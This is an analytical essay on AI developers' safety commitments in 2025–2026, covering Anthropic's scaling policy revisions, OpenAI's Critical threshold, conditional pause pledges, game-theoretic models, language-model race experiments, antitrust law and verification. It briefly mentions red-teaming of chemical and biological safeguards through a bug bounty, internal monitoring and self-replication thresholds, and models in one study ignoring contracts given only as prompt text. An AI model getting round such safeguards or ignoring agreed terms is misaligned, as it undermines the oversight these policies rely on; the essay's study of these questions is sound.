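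The old policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company activated ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its models posed little risk of helping people make biological weapons, although it could not show that the risk was high either. This is like acting at a score of 48 in the hacking example. Anthropic says the policy also led it to build better classifiers to block dangerous requests. But Anthropic was able to put those safeguards in place, so the episode is weak evidence of whether it would have stopped training.

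### What version 3.0 removed and what replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this language. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, and that one executive thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

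Anthropic also stopped specifying ASLs for future models. It had promised that once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, it would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped both that threshold and the promise. Anthropic also made protection against theft by state-backed attackers a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards it already had. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do.

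Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the old promises with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that are explicitly "not hard commitments". It also introduced Risk Reports, in which Anthropic assesses its models every three to six months and explains why it thinks their benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve any report in which Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to dangers its rivals already create.

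Three promises depend on competitors. A "highly capable" model here is one that meets the threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed to make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, unless it loses its significant lead |
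| Every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make a strong safety case | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these requires a delay in a close race against a careless rival, which is the case people worry about most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but this commits it only to considering a pause.

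A non-binding goal can still lead a company to do the work. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, which pays people who find such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. Anthropic graded its own work, but it had published the goal and deadline in advance, so failure would have been embarrassing.

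### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argues that the risk to the world depends on what all developers do. It says that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It also thinks it cannot meet the strictest standards alone, and cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

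The argument is strongest if a pause would only change who leads. It is weaker if a pause might persuade others, and Williams and Freund think a pause could have credibly signaled danger and prompted action. They also argue that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Amodei later proposed new laws, which partly addresses this criticism.

Anthropic's old promise was already conditional, but Williams and Freund point out that the new one reverses the starting point. The company used to begin with strict safeguards and could lower them if rivals were careless. It now begins with weaker ones and adopts stricter ones only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters because Anthropic expects that it will often know too little about its competitors. Suppose that in 20 per cent of cases it knows they are careless, in 20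 per cent it knows they are careful, and in the other 60 it cannot tell. Under the old arrangement it would keep strict safeguards in 80 per cent of cases. Under the new one it would adopt them in 20 per cent, plus any others in which it had a clear lead.

Anthropic's defenders also argue that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that it had crossed a high threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Their view of the revision was rather negative at first and later became more positive. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

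### Did Anthropic break a promise?

There is a straightforward case that Anthropic merely used its right to amend the policy, since the text had always allowed revisions, the exception for rivals' conduct was public, and no threshold had yet required a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, considers unilateral commitments to pause a mistake in the original design.

Critics point to how Anthropic's staff had described the policy. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who told a sceptic that the conditions under which Anthropic committed to pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy stated its lines clearly, not that they would never change.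 He had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause. A prediction market on that question had fallen to about zero by April 2026.

Anthropic followed its own procedure, so it did not violate the policy's text. But it broke a promise in the ordinary sense, because its employees had told doubters that the policy was a firm constraint and the company had benefited from the doubters' trust. Habryka, a severe critic of Anthropic, agrees that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz also gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

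A planner in 2023 could have foreseen some of this by asking who could rewrite the policy. Suppose there was only a 0.5 chance that Anthropic would keep the pause rule until it was needed and, if it did, a 0.9 chance that it would obey the rule. The chance of a pause was 0.45. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. A fixed notice period would help them without preventing Anthropic from correcting mistakes.

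Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether a revision makes a limit stricter. Version 3.0's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons covered AI that could significantly help expert teams cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19, but the AI must replace the rare specialists such a project requires. The lower damage level makes the limit stricter. The replacement requirement loosens it, because a model that only helped a team that already had a specialist might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

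### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research four times since adding it in October 2024. Under version 3.4, a developer meets the threshold if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The developer does not need a model that replaces all its researchers. Twice the normal rate means two years' growth in one year, so if progress normally multiplies effective computing power by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81.

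METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As with the hacking test, the interval includes the limit, which here is 2. The policy also measures against a baseline without significant help from AI, so if AI was already speeding up research before October 2025, 1.9 is too low an estimate of the speed-up over that baseline.

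The measurement for the summer was already disputed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models was low on 15 July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic's August report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the later evidence showed that it had.

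Outsiders cannot settle the question themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

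On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that Anthropic relied on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current ones.

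Acting on a forecast is sensible here, because benchmark scores show faster research only after it has happened. The announcement is also modest evidence for the argument that the new policy makes Anthropic more candid. Anthropic declared a threshold met at an awkward time, just before selling its shares, and might have been slower to do so if the declaration had required a pause. The evidence is only modest because METR's report had made it harder for the company to say nothing.

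Reaching the threshold calls for ambitious security research, much fuller monitoring of AI development inside Anthropic, and Risk Reports with outside review. It requires a delay only if the conditions about competitors are met. Since Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic will struggle to show that it has a clear lead. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

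### Google's pledge on weapons

Google had a much sharper limit than Anthropic's thresholds. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage, the company published AI principles. They ruled out several applications, including weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people. Google said it would continue other work with governments and armed forces, and that it was willing to adapt its approach as it learned.

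The phrase "principal purpose" left some room for argument about whether the limit covered software that helps an army in many ways, but anyone could recognize a weapon without measuring a model's ability. The limit lasted more than six years, until Google removed the whole list, including a similar pledge about surveillance, on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI. The new principles refer to human oversight, international law and human rights. Under the new principles, the likely benefits of AI should substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks.

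Google now weighs each case, so it has given up its limit even if it refuses every weapons contract after 2025. Its reason resembles Anthropic's, but its old promise did not mention competitors. The pledge's clarity made its removal easy to notice but gave nobody outside Google the power to prevent it. In 2026, the US government responded very differently to Anthropic's limits on military use.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

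OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. Under the April 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

Under the framework, OpenAI needed safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm before it released a model at High. At Critical, it also needed them during development, and it had to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard. The framework did not ban the release of a model at Critical. The original framework of December 2023 was stricter in form, because it barred OpenAI from further developing a model still at Critical after safeguards and from releasing one still at High.

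In August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and paused whatever internal work on the model did not meet its strengthened controls. It acted before it was sure, as a developer with a safety margin would. On 1 September it named Astra its first model at that level. Two days later it began a limited release, in which the public version refuses advanced cyber requests and a small group of testers has fuller access.

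A release complied with the framework if OpenAI had specified a Critical standard and its safeguards met that standard. The framework left that judgement to OpenAI, where an internal safety group advises, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee can overrule them. Refusals and restricted access address misuse by customers, but the safeguards required during development must also address theft and what the model itself might do inside the company. Customers can see the refusals but have to rely on OpenAI's account of most of the other safeguards.

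The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, show that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than that developer. Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Limits that bind and limits that start a review

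One way to test whether a limit binds is to ask what happens if a developer crosses it and nobody makes any further decision. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, training would stop until the safeguards were ready. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, development would stop if OpenAI had not yet specified a Critical standard. Once it had, the outcome would depend on OpenAI's view of the safeguards. Under Anthropic's current policy, training continues in most cases while the company carries out its plans and writes its reports.

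A developer can turn a binding limit into a review without changing what it measures. Until 2024, Anthropic automatically required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. Version 2.0 of its policy made this threshold a "checkpoint" that prompts more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought the abilities it had originally considered were dangerous enough to need those safeguards. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but a model that reached the threshold could now keep running while Anthropic decided what to do.

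Anyone planning around a pause can rely on a review only to the extent that it is likely to lead to one. If a quarter of reviews end in a decision to pause and the developer carries out 90 per cent of those decisions, the chance of a pause is about 23 per cent. A regulator that mainly wants information can rely on the same review much more, because Anthropic's next Risk Report is due whether or not the company decides to pause.

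## Pledges to slow down only if rivals do

Under Anthropic's current policy, whether the company must delay a model depends largely on how careful its competitors are and how far behind they are. In the second half of 2026, the heads of several large developers said they wanted the industry to slow down. A developer can sincerely want this and still never slow down if its pledge takes effect only after its rivals act, because those rivals may be waiting for it to act first.

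### How a sincere pledge can fail

In game two, both developers do best by pausing together, but each should pause only if it thinks the probability that the other will pause is above 0.5. Promising each other to pause if the other does doesn't change this, because neither breaks its promise if both race.

A condition that covers several rivals is harder to meet. Suppose a developer will pause only if five rivals all do, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of pausing. The pledge then takes effect with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. For an even chance, each rival would need to be about 87 per cent likely to pause. If the developer also requires proof from each rival, and a rival that pauses has a 95 per cent chance of proving it, the overall chance falls from 59 to 46 per cent.

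Assuming that the developers decide independently is probably too pessimistic, because a serious accident would push all of them towards a pause. If all five always made the same choice, the condition would hold 90 per cent of the time. But if the other developers have also made conditional pledges, one refusal to pause can lead others to refuse.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has an extreme condition of this kind. It enters into force only when 44 named states have ratified it. As of 2025, eight of them had never ratified it and Russia had withdrawn its ratification. Even if each state had independently had a 90 per cent chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 doing so would have been about 1 per cent. Yet North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, so countries can show restraint even when a pledge has not taken effect.

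A developer can make its condition easier to meet. If it pledges to pause once any four of its five rivals do, the chance that the condition is met rises from 59 to 92 per cent. But the fifth rival may then continue alone, which matters a great deal if it is the leader and little if it is two years behind.

An insincere developer also gives up little by making a pledge whose condition is hard to meet. If keeping its word would lower its payoff by 2, and it sees a one-in-ten chance that the condition will be met, the pledge lowers its expected payoff by only 0.2. A pledge with a nearly impossible condition is therefore close to cheap talk, even if the developer could not get out of it.

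### Commitments that respond to each other

Conditional commitments can in principle solve even the prisoners' dilemma. Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet (2010) proved this for two players in *A commitment folk theorem*. In their model, each player may hand its decision to a commitment device, such as a contract or computer program, that responds to the other player's device. The players can then reach, in equilibrium, any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each at least what it could secure alone.

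In game one, each developer can secure 1 by racing, so pausing together, which gives each of them 3, qualifies. Suppose each installs a device with the instruction "pause if the other side has installed this same device, and otherwise race". If both install it, both pause. If one developer switches to plain racing, its rival's device races too, and the developer that switched gets 1 instead of 3. The temptation of 2 disappears because neither developer can race while its rival is still pausing.

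The devices respond to each other's instructions rather than actions, which prevents contradictions. If promises depended on actions, one developer could promise to copy its rival while the rival promised to do the opposite of whatever the first did, and no pair of actions would satisfy both.

This result shows what is possible without showing how likely it is. Both developers racing is still an equilibrium, and so are some lopsided bargains. For example, they could toss a coin to decide whether both pause or only the first races, which would give the first developer an average payoff of 4 and the second 1.5. The developers would still have to agree on one of these outcomes.

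The theorem also assumes that each side can bind itself and that each side's device responds correctly to the other's. A chief executive's announcement meets neither condition, since he can change his mind after seeing what the rival does. A closer equivalent would be a contract that let an outside party shut off both companies' training chips if either broke the terms. No frontier developer has announced an arrangement like this.

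### Restraint without a binding device

Developers might also restrain each other because a disaster would hurt them all. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is above the threshold, a disaster could occur that would permanently end both firms' profits.

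In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at a smaller rate β. A firm that races advances faster by g than one that keeps pace with safety. In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 than if both keep pace with safety. But a firm that slows down alone gives up profit growth of 0.5 × 2 = 1, because its rival doesn't slow down with it.

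The firms' behavior depends on how these figures compare with the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value it has in the model.

| Effective hazard in this example | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race, and they cannot keep pacing together |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Either both race or both pace |
| Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and always racing is not |

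The middle range resembles game two. With a hazard of 0.9, both firms would rather pace together, but neither wants to slow down against a rival that will race whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 if it slows until such a rival catches up and then races, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. The difference is about 1.5 per cent, so in this example even a small chance that the rival would slow down in response would make slowing worthwhile for the leader.

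When the firms in the model do pace, the leader slows first and waits for the follower to catch up, and then both advance as fast as safety improves. Developers have been unwilling to promise to wait like this. Anthropic's policy, for instance, ends one of its duties to delay when the company loses its significant lead. Even in the model, a leader won't wait if safety is too far behind, because it would give up too much growth and still face the risk of disaster during the wait.

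Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a rival can see a firm's progress only after six months, the firm can race unnoticed for that long. With g at 0.5, it would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before the rival could respond. In the middle range, pacing can be sustained only if this lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten it.

Nobody knows which range real developers are in, and the developers themselves may disagree about it. If one thinks the hazard is 0.3 and the other thinks it is 0.9, the first will race whatever the second promises. The model also has only two firms, and safety progresses at the same rate whatever they do. But these firms care about a disaster only because it ends their profits. Companies that also cared about the public would find pacing easier.

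### What people and language models do in a race

Experiments can test whether players slow down when, in theory, they should. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play an AI race that Domingos and Han had already run with people. In each round, two companies choose between Safe development, which advances them by 1, and Unsafe development, which advances them by 1.5 and also pays more immediately. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. The company ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, or the two split it if they tie. But a winner may lose everything, with a probability equal to a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which it chose Unsafe.

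The table compares a company that always plays Safe with one that always plays Unsafe, over a race of average length.

| Maximum risk | Safe against a safe rival | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe is better if the rival is safe with probability above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 109 | Never better |
| 0.6 | 59 | 49 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 12 | 0.03 |

For these two strategies, the race is like game one at the lowest risk and like game two at the others. Players should therefore be much more willing to trust a rival at a risk of 0.9 than at 0.6, but Domingos and Han found no clear difference in people's behaviour between the two. People's choices depended mainly on the opponent's previous move, and they were more likely to play Unsafe after the opponent had. If executives behave similarly, they may react more to a rival's last release than to estimates of danger.

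Pham and colleagues compared 340 records of human play with 420 from seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The figures were 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 for Claude Opus 5, 54 for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73 and 83 for three Gemini models. Each model also used a narrower range of strategies than people did.

The models' choices depended heavily on the prompt. When Pham and colleagues changed the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's willingness to take risks, measured separately, had almost no relation to how they played. Pham and colleagues also found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22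 per cent of the time. It was not one of the seven models, which may have understood the game better.

Players in that race could not communicate, so it did not test pledges. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested them using 1,535 scenarios, such as two governments deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each of 15 models played against itself, and the models chose what was best for both sides together 61 per cent of the time. They did so 47 per cent of the time in prisoners' dilemmas and 57 per cent of the time in games with the same structure as game two.

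Cobben and colleagues gave six models various ways to cooperate. A mediator that privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of good outcomes by 31 percentage points. Binding contracts raised it by only 3, the smallest gain of the five methods, so non-binding messages did at least as well. The contracts probably did worse than expected because they existed only as text in the prompt, and nothing stopped a model from ignoring them.

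Messages and contracts both made things worse in Chicken, a game in which each driver does best by going straight while the other swerves, but both going straight is a disaster. Crashes rose from 6 per cent to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts, because models often went straight when they predicted that the other side would swerve. Unconditional promises to pause could have the same effect on companies if a company profits from racing alone and disaster comes only when both race. A conditional pledge avoids this because a rival that races can't count on the other company to pause.

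Neither study can estimate the chance that a company will keep a pledge. A language model has no investors to satisfy and loses nothing if the imagined disaster happens. Its answers can also change with details that would hardly affect a board of directors. For example, when Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the share of good outcomes fell by about 11 percentage points. The results are better evidence about AI agents that might one day negotiate for companies. They can also help researchers choose, at little expense, which kinds of pledge to test with people.

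### The first conditional statements

OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company relax its safeguards after a rival's careless release. This clause works in the opposite direction from a conditional pause. One such release is enough to trigger it, though OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed. If each of five rivals independently has a 10 per cent chance of a careless release, OpenAI has a 41 per cent chance of gaining the option to relax its safeguards.

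In June 2026 Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated slowdown. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes what appears to be the central passage, in which the company said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause", provided that "other developers at or near the frontier" did the same "in a verifiable manner".

Each part of this statement leaves a gap. "Expect" makes it more a forecast of the company's behaviour than a promise. "At or near the frontier" doesn't name the rivals, so Anthropic could choose which developers to count. And rivals could not easily have provided verification at the time. Employees of the leading developers wrote in a July letter that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the frontier. If they were right, no company could have met Anthropic's condition in June, even if it had wanted to.

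More than 1,300 people eventually signed the letter. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the missing tools (Fortune, 2026). They neither promised to stop working nor asked their employers to pause immediately. The letter is therefore weak evidence of what any company would do, but good evidence that many employees would welcome a slowdown. Their support should make it a little easier for a company to slow down.

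Altman took a similar position after the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. According to Inc. Russia, he thought the main difficulty was finding a method that would neither let the largest developers use regulation to shut out competitors nor look like collusion between them.

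By September he was discussing the idea inside OpenAI. Ghaffary and Metz report in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff* that he told employees the company could slow down, perhaps together with several others, though some might not agree. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had gone further in a recent post, where he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had established "shared safety bars". Under his approach a company would slow down first and agree on standards later, but he did not commit OpenAI to doing so.

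### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed unconditionally only to the first, admitting embedded evaluators. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that the steps need not come strictly in order, and that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

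The slowdown therefore depends on the second and third steps, and Anthropic cannot take either alone. The essay didn't say that Anthropic would slow by a given amount if certain companies did the same. A rival that wanted to accept the offer would have had to negotiate its terms first.

Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes the replies that came within nine hours. Elon Musk, who runs xAI through SpaceX, wrote "Dario is right." Altman wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that the details needed working through. None of the three named a speed, a date or a condition. Only Altman added a specific commitment, promising to admit embedded evaluators too.

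These replies were easy to make, but they may still have been useful. If Anthropic had the payoffs of game two and thought there was a 0.4 chance that OpenAI would join a pause, Altman's public agreement might have raised that estimate above the 0.5 it needed. Raising the estimate would be reasonable only if a developer that intended to race was less likely to agree in public. But legislators were threatening tougher measures, which gave almost any chief executive a reason to agree.

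### Who goes first

David Sacks, who had by then left the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (an attempt to get rules that would protect them from competitors) or an election-season trick.

The dare makes some sense in game two. If one developer pauses first and its rival can see this, the rival gets 4 by pausing and 3 by racing, so it pauses too. In game one, the rival gets 5 by racing and 3 by pausing, so it races and leaves the first developer with 0. Suppose a developer has the payoffs of game two and thinks its rival does too with probability q. It gets 4q on average if it pauses first, and 1 if it doesn't, because both then race. It should therefore pause first if q exceeds 0.25, compared with 0.5 when both must choose at once.

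Sacks was wrong to treat a developer's refusal to go first as proof of insincerity. The developer may be insincere, but it may also believe that its rivals are probably playing game one, or that they couldn't tell whether it had paused. With five rivals, going first also works only if enough of them follow.

A short pause limits the risk, because a developer that stops for a month and resumes unless its rivals respond loses at most about a month. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks came close to this, though it wasn't conditional on what rivals did. But Anthropic didn't tell its rivals what response would persuade it to extend the delay, so they had no specific offer to accept.

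### Chinese developers

An agreement between American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. Berkowitz quotes Amodei as saying that companies in democracies can slow down only until they use up the American companies' lead. If they slow down more, Amodei wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead.

Amodei has said that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Suppose it is nine months, and Chinese developers keep advancing at the speed American ones used to. If the Americans slow to half their former speed, the lead lasts 18 months. If they slow to 80 per cent of it, the lead lasts 45 months. These figures are probably too low if Chinese developers depend partly on copying American advances, because a slowdown would leave them less to copy. So Amodei's limit allows a substantial slowdown, but not an indefinite one.

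Chinese companies could also prevent a slowdown from starting. Anthropic's June condition covers developers "at or near the frontier", and a company six months behind might count as near. If it does, one Chinese developer that carries on or refuses inspection can release Anthropic from its pledge. Anthropic could reduce this problem by stating how far behind a company can be and still count.

Amodei suggested starting with easier agreements. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, was the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. This is plausible if both sides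 slow down, but it won't do much to reassure a government that doubts the other side will comply.

### Antitrust law

American companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal in themselves ("per se"). They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, though a court might be persuaded to weigh its benefits.

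Safety is a weaker defence than one might expect. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding for contracts would lead to dangerous buildings. It held that companies cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Developers who say that a race makes AI dangerous would make a similar argument.

Each company may still slow down by itself, even if it expects others to follow, because collusion requires an agreement. A public conditional pledge is riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of inviting its only rival to collude. On a public earnings call, Valassis had said that it would stop competing for the rival's customers and raise its prices, but would resume competing if the rival didn't do the same. Valassis settled. A conditional pledge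 to pause AI development has a different purpose, but it also tells rivals that the company will act if they do.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny can deter developers from cooperating even when cooperation would clearly benefit the public. Lawfare describes several remedies. Congress could create a safe harbour for safety cooperation, perhaps modelled on the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. Without new laws, the Justice Department and the FTC could announce that they would judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. But this guidance would do more for joint research than for a joint pause, which restricts competition much more directly.

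Altman and Amodei can both be right about how serious the legal obstacles are, because Altman was talking about safety work that OpenAI can do alone and Amodei about joint limits. ABC News reports Altman's view that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

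If developers wait for an antitrust exemption, their pledges depend on another condition they don't control. If the chance of an exemption is 0.5 and the chance that all five rivals comply is 0.59, the chance of a joint pause is about 0.3. An exemption could also let companies use a pause to protect their profits. Congress could reduce this risk by exempting only agreements on published safety limits and excluding any agreement on prices or customers.

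### Shared thresholds

In November, OpenAI's leaders proposed tying the industry's pace to measured capability. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested that developers use perplexity as a common measure for shared limits, and he published OpenAI's own scores. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score means better prediction. A model that always gave the actual next word a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

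A common measure such as perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, would help with conditional pledges because each developer could see when its rivals reached a threshold. But the companies would have to score their models on the same text, which none of them had used in training. Perplexity is also only loosely related to how dangerous a model is. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a developer might stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

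Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, developed the idea in a post on 30 November, the same day that Amodei proposed new laws. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would loosen them as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

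Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. They did not make this commitment conditional on what rivals do. But a developer could sincerely believe until very late that people were still in control, so the commitment is unlikely to slow OpenAI soon. The thresholds could restrict the company much earlier, but they depend on an agreement. Constantin notes that the post did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

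OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. The company said its pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". It could still have made its proposal more credible by naming a first threshold and promising to respect it for, say, three months while others decided whether to join. Rivals would then have had a definite commitment to match, and the time limit would have limited OpenAI's losses if they refused.

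The temptation to race may also be growing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*, reported on 4 December that Brockman had made "time-discounted revenue" the company's guiding goal before a stock market listing planned for 2027. Other reports said that its sales growth had stalled. Discounting means valuing money less the later it arrives. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the more heavily firms discount the future, the harder pacing is to sustain. Every company discounts to some extent, so the goal does not show that OpenAI has become less patient. It also does not contradict the November post, which sets no threshold that would restrict OpenAI's sales yet.

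## Checking whether a commitment is kept

OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds left open who would check that developers respected them. Without such a check, even a severe penalty may deter nobody. The earlier condition, that the penalty K must be at least as large as the temptation T, assumed that others would always notice a breach. Suppose they notice it only with probability d, and that a breach they notice costs the developer F, an amount that depends mostly on laws, contracts and company structure. Breaking the promise then costs d × F on average, so the commitment holds when

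d × F ≥ T.

If a party gains T = 10 by breaking a commitment and loses F = 30 if caught, the chance of detection must be at least one in three to remove the incentive to break it. If T rises to 30, detection must be certain, and above 30 no amount of checking is enough.

This version assumes that a developer keeps its gain even if it is caught. If it also had to delete the model it had secretly trained, it would gain T only when it escaped detection, and the required chance of detection would fall to T / (T + F), or 25 per cent. False alarms raise the required chance. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest developer 10 per cent of the time, that developer loses 3 on average, so the chance of catching a real breach must rise from 33 to 43 per cent.

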